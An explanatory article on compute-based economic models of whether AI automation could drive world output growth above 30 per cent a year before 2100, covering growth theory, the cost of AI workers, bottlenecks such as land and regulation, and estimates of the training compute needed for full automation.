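# Compute-based models of explosive economic growth from AI and their probability estimates for this century

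## What is explosive growth, and which ideas from growth theory do the estimates use?

Explosive growth means growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. World output has never grown that fast. Economists and AI researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence could cause such growth before 2100 by doing the work that people now do, including inventing new technology. Some of their models, called compute-based models, treat computing power as the input that lets machines replace workers and researchers, and use its growth to estimate when that replacement would happen and how it would affect the economy.

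*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses the 30 per cent threshold, which is roughly ten times the present growth rate. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent a year, and in about 2.6 years at 30 per cent. After a decade, output is a third larger at the lower rate and almost fourteen times its starting level at the higher rate.

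A world economy recovering from a disaster can pass a test for explosive growth that uses only the growth rate. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and rebuilding raised it to 84 the next year, output would have grown by 40 per cent but would still be below its pre-war level. To exclude such cases, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require GWP to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. They also specify output as statistical agencies would measure it under good conditions, with new kinds of product included.

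### The growth record

Economic growth has sped up over very long periods. In the historical series that Davidson uses, compiled by his colleague David Roodman, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. At 0.03 per cent a year, output takes about 2,300 years to double. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so extending the pattern implies growth of 30 per cent a year within decades. Roodman fitted a curve to the series which, if extended, reaches infinite world output by 2047.

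Since 1900, by contrast, output per person in the richest and most technically advanced countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year, with no sign of acceleration. World income per person grew by 1.72 per cent a year between 1900 and 2016, according to Maddison Project figures in HumanProgress' *Global income is rising*. Total output has grown faster because population has grown too. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5 per cent in 2025 and forecasts 3.1 per cent for 2026, as Khaleej Times reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

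The older figures are much weaker evidence than the recent ones. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025), a series that starts in the year 1, uses World Bank data from 1990 onward. It extends back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, and before 1820 it relies on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Its compilers round everything before 1990 because the underlying data are uncertain. Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced the latest revision of the Maddison data, concludes that the world economy only started to accelerate after 1820, although pockets of growth existed earlier. If that is right, there has been one great acceleration, the Industrial Revolution. One acceleration is good evidence that growth can change pace, but it gives little support to a law that predicts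 when the next change will come.

Davidson puts some weight on both records and relies more on the recent one for near-term forecasts. To choose between them for longer-term forecasts, a forecaster needs to explain why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up, and growth theory offers an explanation.

### Capital, labour and technology

The basic tool is a production function, an equation for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A common form is

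Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. A typical value is one third, about the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

With that value, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 per cent, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The extra gain arises because ideas are not used up. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same design as the first.

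Capital grows when people save part of each year's output and invest it in new machines, and it shrinks as old machines wear out. More capital means more output to invest, but this feedback loop is weak. If labour and technology stay constant, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, until all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from technology. On a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of output per person in this equation is the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α), which is one and a half times the growth rate of A when α is one third.

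Many long-range forecasts, including those behind climate projections, assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. In such a model, nothing can change the pace of invention, including AI. Estimates of explosive growth therefore need an equation for how new technology is produced.

### The research equation

Most of them use a semi-endogenous growth model. In this kind of model research drives growth, but new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more research. The central equation is

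growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

up to a constant that sets the units. R is research input, such as the number of researchers or the money they spend. The exponent λ (lambda) governs how much faster technology advances when more research happens at once; a value below one means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) governs how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Letters vary between papers: Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for this second exponent and keep β for the exponent on capital.

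For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant. R^λ must then grow exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research input and the second at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research. It is the percentage by which a technology's level rises in the long run when research input rises by 1 per cent.

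Erdil and Besiroglu quote 0.32 as an estimate of r for the US economy. If research input grows by 4 per cent a year, technology then grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 per cent a year. With α at one third, output per person grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, close to the actual rate in the richest countries since 1900. (The 4 per cent is assumed for illustration, so the match does not test the theory.) At the same value of r, ideas get harder to find so steeply that an economy has to multiply its research input by about 8.7 to double its level of technology. If research input stopped growing, technology would continue to improve, but more and more slowly.

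This explains why growth in output per person has only held steady even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years. The model also implies that growth will slow this century as population growth and the supply of new researchers decline. Davidson therefore considers stagnation plausible, as well as explosive growth.

The economist Philip Trammell observes in a forum essay, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, that papers on AI and growth, including his own, have almost always used the semi-endogenous model of innovation. Their results therefore agree partly because they share this approach. Erdil and Besiroglu think the model fits the historical record fairly well, but still advise giving some weight to rival theories in which institutions matter more than the number of people looking for ideas.

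### How easily one input replaces another

A production function also includes an assumption about what happens when one input becomes abundant and another does not. Economists express this assumption as the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. When the elasticity is high, one input can easily replace the other.

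A bakery starts with one baker and one oven, which matter equally at first, and then expands to a hundred ovens with the same baker. If the elasticity of substitution between bakers and ovens is 0.5, the standard formula has output rising by a factor of 1.98, and even unlimited ovens would at most double it. Output rises tenfold if the elasticity is one and about thirtyfold if it is two. The scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other becomes, only if the elasticity is below one. The scarce input is then called a bottleneck (some economists say "weak link").

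Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), cites evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is currently no greater than one. Adding machines therefore does not sustain growth unless technology also makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek see the central question as whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

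The same reasoning applies to research, which consists of many tasks. If a machine does nine tenths of them a thousand times faster, the remaining tenth still limits how much research as a whole speeds up. How much it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplications. They use total FLOP for the amount of computing a job takes, such as training an AI system, and FLOP per second for a machine's speed. Erdil and Besiroglu use a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year.

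Raw compute understates progress because better software gets more out of the same chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. At that rate, software efficiency roughly triples each year, so a laboratory that also doubled its chips in a year would increase its effective compute about sixfold.

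The two components grow for different reasons. Chips are capital, and a firm can buy more of them out of its revenue. Better software comes from research, which can be described by an equation like the one above with its own value of r. Better chip designs also come from research. A compute-based model therefore has to track several stocks at once. AI that improves software may also speed up research on chips.

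### Explosive and hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises so fast that output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date, called the singularity date. This can happen when the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the yearly increase in output as proportional to Y^c, where Y is output. The economy grows at a constant rate if c equals one and hyperbolically if c is above one.

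That definition does not include the figure of 30 per cent. The table below gives growth rates, in per cent a year, for three invented economies. The first grows steadily at 35 per cent. The other two start at 3 per cent and follow the hyperbolic equation, one with c = 2 and one with c = 1.1. The 74 years in the last row run from 2026 to 2100.

| Years from start | Steady growth | Hyperbolic, c = 2 | Hyperbolic, c = 1.1 |
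|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 35 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 35 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 74 | 35 | singularity in year 33 | 3.9 |

The steady economy has explosive growth but never reaches a singularity. The economy with c = 2 grows at ordinary rates for two decades and reaches 30 per cent growth only three years before its singularity. With c = 1.1, growth is also hyperbolic but takes 300 years to reach 30 per cent. Showing that c exceeds one therefore doesn't prove that growth will be explosive this century. The speed also depends on where growth starts and how long the process can run.

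Published models show the same separation. In one model by Erdil and Besiroglu, output grows steadily at more than 30 per cent a year without any improvement in technology, provided that AI workers are cheap enough to build. Trammell and Korinek model a fully automated economy in which land is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase, and has a 5 per cent share of output. The growth rate rises more than tenfold, then levels off.

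No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must stop describing the world by the singularity date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes one way this could happen. As AI takes over more of its own improvement, each round takes less time and the growth rate climbs. But some steps have a minimum duration, so the growth rate levels off at a very fast exponential pace, and later the technology reaches absolute limits. Growth on this path could go well above 30 per cent a year without staying hyperbolic.

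The literature does not use "explosive" consistently. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use it for superexponential growth, meaning any growth whose rate increases over time. They set no threshold, so the 30 per cent definition does not apply to their results. Superexponential growth is a wider class than hyperbolic growth. For example, a growth rate that doubles every ten years is superexponential but not hyperbolic, because it rises without limit but is finite at every date.

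### Arrival and effect

Every estimate for this century depends on when AI able to replace most human labour arrives and how growth changes after that. Compute-based models estimate the arrival date from how much effective compute it would take to train such an AI and when someone could afford it. Growth after that date depends mostly on r and on the elasticities of substitution.

Some definitions of transformative AI include its effect on growth. Davidson wrote his report partly to check the forecasts of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to around 20 to 30 per cent a year. Under that definition, the probability of transformative AI is also the probability of explosive growth, or of something near it. Erdil and Besiroglu instead define the AI by the work it can do, which leaves its effect on growth open. The probability of explosive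 growth this century also depends on when the AI arrives, since AI that arrives in 2095 would have only five years to lift growth above the threshold, compared with sixty for AI that arrives in 2040.

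## Why would full automation push growth above 30 per cent, and what could stop it?

Full automation would remove a limit that has held growth back since the late nineteenth century, when higher output stopped bringing more workers. For most of history, a good harvest fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised later harvests. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. Since then capital has kept growing with output, while the workforce has grown independently of it. A firm can spend revenue on new machines, but when it hires a worker it usually takes that worker from another employer. If machines could do everything workers do, higher output would lead to more of every input.

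Labour is also the largest input. Tamay Besiroglu put labour's share of world output at 65 to 70 per cent in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024).

### Growth when capital does all the work

Suppose that machines do all the work and technology stays constant. Output is then Y = A × K, where A is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. Doubling capital doubles output, so the diminishing returns that stop growth in an economy with a fixed workforce disappear. People invest a share s of output, and a share δ (delta) of the capital wears out each year. Capital and output then grow together at

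growth rate = s × Y/K − δ

If an economy saves 25 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, growth of 30 per cent requires yearly output of 1.4 times the capital stock. Each $100 of capital then yields $140 a year. A quarter of this, $35, is invested in new capital, $5 of which replaces what wore out. The stock ends the year at $130 and grows at the same rate the next year.

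The actual ratio is far lower. Erdil and Besiroglu put American output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, or about $29 of output for every $100 of capital. At the same saving and depreciation rates, that ratio gives growth of about 2 per cent a year, so full automation would leave growth roughly where it is now if the ratio did not change. Higher saving could not raise growth to 30 per cent at this ratio either, because people would have to invest more than their whole output.

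Output per dollar of capital would therefore have to rise about fivefold. Better technology could achieve that, and so could machine workers that cost little compared with what they produce.

### What a machine worker can cost

The second possibility is the basis of one of three arguments for explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's review. Their model has two inputs, workers and other capital, and a worker can be a person or an AI system. Technology never improves. The economy can add AI workers at a price of c dollars each, and it grows fastest if 70 per cent of investment goes into AI workers and the rest into other capital. Once AI workers far outnumber people, the model, fitted to the American economy of 2019, gives

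output per dollar of capital = 1,262 × c^(−0.7)

The table applies this to several prices, again with saving of 25 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent.

| Price of an AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11 |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33 |
| $5,000 | 3.2 | 76 |

If an AI worker costs $15,000, growth is explosive even without new technology or automated research, but an AI worker that costs $150,000 does no more for growth than today's capital.

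Erdil and Besiroglu get $15,000 by assuming that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain and run on a leading data-centre chip from 2023. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as their best guess, the price is $150,000, and they concede that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current hardware prices. But those prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall to a tenth of their current level in a little over eight years.

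The $15,000 figure is probably too low. It spreads the cost of the chip and its electricity over three years, so it is the cost of one year's work, whereas growth in the model depends on the price of adding a worker to the stock. On the same assumptions about the chip, that price is about $36,000, half of it for electricity, and growth falls from 33 to 15 per cent. Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than 5 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with depreciation of 30 per cent, explosive growth would require a saving rate of about 40 per cent, which some East Asian countries have reached. Neither the $15,000 nor the $36,000 includes a robot body. Industrial robots for tasks such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one at that price, growth would be only about 4 per cent.

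Besiroglu told the Hear This Idea podcast that growth could be explosive even if a human-equivalent AI worker cost around $100,000 a year, provided that the economy invested enough of its income. The required share is about three quarters of output, according to the formula in his own review.

Other considerations favour a lower price. Developers pay to train a system once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for. They can also copy the best system, whereas employers have to hire from the whole range of human ability. Software may become more efficient than the brain. The number of chips is also rising fast. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million brain-equivalent workers, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that pace continued, Nvidia chips could run 180 million AI workers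 within about three and a half years, which is as many people as the United States employed in 2019.

### Automating production alone

Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their survey, reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of models. They find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. It is enough for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to rise above one, so machines do not have to be perfect substitutes for workers. The effects of automating research alone are less certain and depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

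In the simplest model, A measures how many machines one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, growth is exponential. If A improves at a steady rate, the growth rate itself rises, though not hyperbolically. The rise can be slow. If technology improved by 1.3 per cent a year, the rate consistent with recent growth in rich countries, output per dollar of capital would take about 120 years to climb from 0.29 to 1.4. The finding that growth would accelerate is therefore much better supported than any claim that it would pass 30 per cent this century. Passing 30 per cent by then would require machine workers to be cheap when they arrive, or technology to improve faster than it does now.

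Automation also has to extend to the production of consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but people are still needed to make what households buy. If capital and labour are complements in making those goods (an elasticity of substitution below one), the supply of labour limits consumption however many machines there are. If the elasticity is one, the growth rate of consumption equals the growth rate of capital multiplied by capital's exponent in the production function. With an exponent of one third, a capital stock growing by 30 per cent a year raises consumption by 10 per cent a year.

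Rising wages will eventually make machine labour worth buying even if robots never get cheaper, as long as somebody can build a machine that does all human work at some price. Trammell and Korinek infer from this that rapid growth is likely at some point, though their argument does not show when.

### Increasing returns from ideas

Another of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments does depend on research speeding up. An economy that doubles its machines and AI workers can duplicate everything it does, which doubles its output. It also doubles its research input. If returns to research (r) are 0.32, this raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent in the long run, so output reaches two and a half times its original level. The larger output pays for more than another doubling of machines and AI workers, so growth accelerates.

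The argument still holds if duplication works less well than that. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that money can buy rise by 1 per cent and technology stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic whenever r + d is greater than one. With r at 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68, and estimates of d for the American economy are close to one. The difficulty of research could therefore stop the feedback loop by itself only if it were much greater than the evidence suggests.

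Explosive growth of this kind could take a long time to reach 30 per cent a year. An economy that started at a ratio of 0.29 would need a fivefold improvement in technology, and at r = 0.32 that takes roughly 150 times as much research input. The argument is stronger if AI workers are cheap. An economy that already grows by 11 per cent because its AI workers cost $50,000 each needs only to double its level of technology to reach about 27 per cent. That takes 8.7 times the research input, which the economy could supply after about twenty years of 11 per cent growth, although technology would lag somewhat behind.

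### A one-off surge

The remaining argument relies on a level effect, a single rise in output that leaves later growth unchanged, and requires neither faster research nor full automation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, machines take over 90 per cent of tasks and perform them in practically unlimited quantity, while people concentrate on the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold.

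A hundredfold rise in output averages more than 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, only if it takes less than 18 years. Over 80 years, it averages about 6 per cent. Besiroglu suggested on the Hear This Idea podcast that automation might raise output by a factor of 100 to 1,000 within two or three decades, and that this would count as explosive growth. A thousandfold rise in 20 years averages 41 per cent a year, but a hundredfold rise in 30 years averages only 17 per cent. Growth could peak above these averages, since automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks and adds the most output.

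Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their least robust argument. It assumes far more computing power than exists today. If machines added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation.

### Land and energy

All three arguments assume that money can buy more of every input to production, but land is an exception. In Trammell and Korinek's fully automated economy, if land's share of income is constant, growth levels off at the growth rate of technology divided by that share. They put the share of all natural resources below 5 per cent and see no appreciable rise in it. If technology improves by 1.3 per cent a year, output can grow by 26 per cent a year with a land share of 5 per cent, or 13 per cent with a share of 10 per cent. Growth would also approach this limit slowly. If automation left output per dollar of capital at today's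 level, growth would start near 3 per cent and reach about 14 per cent after a century.

If AI also did the research, land would not prevent hyperbolic growth as long as its share of income stayed constant. Land and materials would constrain growth more if they were strong complements to everything else, because their share would then rise as machines became abundant. In that case growth would eventually slow, though Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

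Earth has a lot of room for economic expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu note that about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. If output needed land in proportion, it could grow 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30 per cent a year. They also compare world energy consumption with incoming sunlight, but their review puts the share at about 0.1 per cent in one passage and 0.01 per cent in another. Trammell and Korinek put it below 0.02 per cent. The discrepancy between the two passages changes the time to reach the limit by only about nine years, because anything growing by 30 per cent a year grows tenfold in that time. On any of these figures, energy use could grow at that rate for at least 26 years before it matched incoming sunlight.

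These calculations show that land and sunlight leave room for a few decades of explosive growth, but not that anyone could build power stations fast enough.

Erdil and Besiroglu also try a cruder method that uses only the historical record. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. Extrapolating from this gives a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rates rise another tenfold. A single event is weak evidence for estimating a probability, and they settle on a lower figure.

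### The time needed to build

Savings take time to become working factories and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu model this delay by letting investment follow saving gradually. In one of their cases, the delay reduces growth to about 60 per cent of what it would otherwise be, which they consider a small effect compared with the other uncertainties.

The delay matters for an economy close to the threshold. In the earlier example, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year because its output is 1.4 times its capital stock. An average delay of two years lowers that growth to 20 per cent, and five years lowers it to 15 per cent. With the two-year delay, output would have to be about 2.2 times the capital stock to restore growth of 30 per cent.

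The fastest precedents fall well short of 30 per cent. China grew by around 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached around 15 per cent at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that explosive growth is only twice China's peak rate, and that AI would help build what such growth requires. Davidson adds that people already run businesses that grow by 30 per cent a year, and that biological populations can grow faster still. The comparison with businesses is weaker than it looks, because a single firm can buy equipment from suppliers that grow slowly. When the whole economy grows by 30 per cent a year, the makers of steel, chips and machine tools have to keep pace.

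### Regulation

Governments could limit the training of large AI systems, ban AI in places such as courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers run short of training data. Such rules are easier to enforce because advanced AI requires so much computing power, and large data centres are hard to hide.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the rules would hold for decades. The economic and military gains from AI would tempt governments to break them, and better software would keep lowering the compute a developer needs. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway,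 and England repealed the bans.

That case shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading to countries that want it. It is weaker evidence about whether the leading countries could agree to hold back at home. Regulation also does not have to be permanent to prevent explosive growth this century. If human-level AI arrived in 2070, a thirty-year delay would be enough.

The agreement would have to include nearly everyone, though. Davidson argues that one country without restrictions would be enough, and arithmetically he is right if that country grows fast enough. If a country with 5 per cent of world output grew by 40 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, world growth would exceed 30 per cent in about 13 years.

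### Who would buy the output?

When a population doubles, the number of customers doubles too. AI workers don't buy goods, so the same people would have to consume or invest many times more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder, especially if AI does little to improve technology and people can only buy more of existing goods. But they argue that most people are very far from having all they could use. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new inventions.

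People might also stop saving once they were rich, which would cut off the supply of new machines. Trammell and Korinek show that, in the standard model of saving, this does not happen fast enough to keep the growth rate from rising. Saving would fall fast enough only if people became less and less willing, as they grew richer, to give up consumption now for more later.

Some buyers will insist on a human therapist, teacher or athlete. How much this would slow growth depends on how readily they accept substitutes. Davidson points out that tastes differ, so a group that did not mind machine-made services could grow explosively on its own and come to dominate world output.

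### Physical limits and the statistics

Whether physical limits could constrain growth this century depends on how far away they are. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the laws of physics would allow about 10^40 FLOP of computation a year on Earth, enough to run 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million for every person alive. If each worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, the possible expansion would shrink to a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

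Technology may reach a ceiling earlier. Davidson replies that growth could continue even then, because the growth rate of a fully automated economy at the ceiling would equal the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. If the ceiling is high, this rate could be well above 30 per cent for as long as materials and energy last.

Explosive growth might also occur without showing up in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP), from which statisticians derive GWP. Agencies are slow to include new kinds of product, and they leave out much of the benefit of free services such as online encyclopedias. The known errors are small, however. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have raised American growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 per cent. They also find that revisions to early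 GDP estimates show no consistent bias in the large rich economies. But those results come from economies that changed slowly, so they are weak evidence that the errors would stay small in an economy whose products change completely every few years.

### How likely is each objection to be decisive?

Erdil and Besiroglu give each of nine objections a rating that stands for a range of probabilities.

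| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth, per cent |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33 |
| Land, energy or slow-to-build capital | 10–33 |
| Slow automation of the hardest tasks | 10–33 |
| AI too unreliable to use without supervision | 10–33 |
| Statistics that miss the growth | 10–33 |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10 |
| Preference for human-made goods and services | 1–10 |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10 |
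| Physical limits | 1–10 |

Slow automation and unreliable AI both leave some tasks to people, so their effect on growth depends on how much those tasks hold back the rest. The growing difficulty of research gets a low rating because cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth without research. Earlier technologies such as electricity and computers changed a great deal, but they didn't let investment multiply labour.

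No single objection is likely to be decisive, but the chance that at least one of the nine is decisive is higher. If they were independent, the chance that none of them applied would be 57 per cent with every rating at the low end of its range and 9 per cent with every rating at the high end. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because very capable AI that is good at getting around one bottleneck is probably good at getting around others. This raises the chance that all the objections fail. The ratings are judgements, and the final verdict is not calculated from them.

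They judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all human work, which on their scale means between 33 and 66 per cent. They regard anything below 20 per cent as unreasonably low. Davidson similarly gives a less than 50 per cent chance that some bottleneck prevents growth of 30 per cent, though he says he spent very little time on the question.

In the introduction to their review, Erdil and Besiroglu make the stronger claim that the odds are about even that widespread automation will both happen and be followed by explosive growth this century. For both claims to be true, near-complete automation by 2100 would need a probability of at least 75 per cent. They do not argue for that figure and refer readers to forecasts of how much compute such AI would require.

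## How do compute-based models predict when work is automated?

Compute-based models predict full automation in the year when developers can first afford a training run that meets the training requirement. This requirement is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all the tasks people do.

Davidson built such a model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*. He defines "takeoff" as the period in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human mental work to being able to do all of it. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, coded the model and later published its own, *GATE* (2025), which also calculates how much people would choose to invest.

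### From spending to effective compute

Davidson multiplies three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Developers can spend more on a run if they use a larger share of the world's AI chips or if the world buys more chips. Davidson guesses that the share could triple each year until it reaches a cap, and that total spending on chips would double about every three years. He bases his guess about total spending on semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime. He also caps spending on the largest run at about 1 per cent of world output.

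In the model, research improves chips and software according to a semi-endogenous equation. Past data suggest that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling for software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. These ratios are the returns to research (r), which the estimate for the US economy puts at 0.32. But a larger research budget takes time to have an effect. If growth in yearly spending on chip research rose from 5 to 17 per cent, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10 per cent growth.

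The predicted timing depends heavily on when investors recognise what AI is worth, a point Davidson calls "wake-up". He assumes this happens once AI could automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and that research inputs grow at their old rates until then. After wake-up, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year. Growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year when developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips, and both rates exclude any help from AI itself.

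### What it means to automate a task

Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, meaning work that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. For a plumber, finding the cause of a leak counts, but turning the wrench does not. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

His full *Takeoff speeds report* sets two further conditions. First, firms must find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and be able to do so within a year if they make it a priority. Second, there must be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI would have to be able to write more than a billion a day to automate email.

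The number of chips rarely delays automation in the model. When Davidson wrote, a chip that performed about 10^14 FLOP per second rented for about $1 an hour, so ten chips could match his estimate of the brain's computing power for about $10 an hour. But he calculates when AI could replace people, leaving out the time that firms, customers and regulators would take to allow this. He considers the model more reliable on what AI can do than on its economic impact.

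### The training requirement and the brain

Davidson's median training requirement is 10^36 FLOP. It comes from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Cotra that uses the human brain to estimate how much compute an AI would need.

The simplest comparison is between AI training and a human lifetime. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Training an AI to do all human work with present methods must take more than that, because Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much, and no AI can yet do all human work.

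AI systems need far more training examples than people do, and the compute needed to train them depends on how long each example takes, which Cotra calls the horizon length. A model with a short horizon has to run for only a few seconds to learn from one example, while a model with a long horizon may have to run for months.

By a rough calculation, the compute needed to train AI changes by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on whether it has to practise long projects from start to finish or can learn to do them from short exercises. Davidson assumes that an AI as capable as a person would run on 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 software. At that rate, 10^36 FLOP could run it for about three trillion years, enough for about 40 trillion month-long examples. The same number of ten-second examples would need only about 4 × 10^30 FLOP.

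Davidson based his estimate of the compute needed to train AI that can automate all work on Cotra's probability distribution for transformative AI. He multiplied her requirement by ten because he considers full automation harder. He also cut the probability that training would take more compute than evolution used, from 10 to 4 per cent.

The brain comparison has one notable success. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of his day. *GATE* notes that chips improving at their usual pace would close that gap in about 40 years, and that computers did become good at vision by about 2016. This is a single case chosen after the fact, so it is weak evidence for a forecast about all human work.

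The evidence that compute drives progress in general is better. Researchers can predict a model's average performance fairly well from its size and the data and compute used to train it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also argues that compute will run short before data does. When training is scaled efficiently, model size and data grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs only ten times as much data. The argument is weaker for tasks such as robotics, where useful data are scarce and skills learned in simulation may not transfer to the real world.

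This evidence supports the view that more compute makes AI more capable, but it does not show that 10^36 FLOP, or any other amount, would be enough for AI to do every task. Davidson assumes in his model that some amount would be enough even with existing ideas, and that better ideas only reduce the amount needed.

### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson also has to estimate how much AI can do before it reaches the full requirement. His best guess is that AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks would need a ten-thousandth of the full requirement, or 10^32 FLOP of effective compute. He considers anything from a tenth to a hundred-millionth plausible.

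The evidence for this gap is indirect. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing a fifth of tasks to performing all of them, which gives a gap of about 100,000-fold. Comparisons with human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with 10 per cent more brain capacity score about five points higher on IQ tests, so a tenfold increase would add about 120 points if the pattern held. A tenfold larger AI model needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap might be only a hundredfold.

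The IQ argument extrapolates a small difference between people far beyond the observed range. It also assumes intelligence is a single scale, although AI can be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. That unevenness would widen the gap, because AI could take over many tasks long before it could do the rest. But automating half of a job may be so difficult for firms that AI good enough to do it is nearly good enough to do the whole job.

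### How automated research feeds back

In the model, AI speeds up its own progress by doing some of the research on software and chips, and by raising economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

When AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can put twice as much work into the other half. If AI also doubles the work done on its half, research output doubles. If AI does far more than that, output can rise up to eightfold under Davidson's assumption about how easily one task replaces another.

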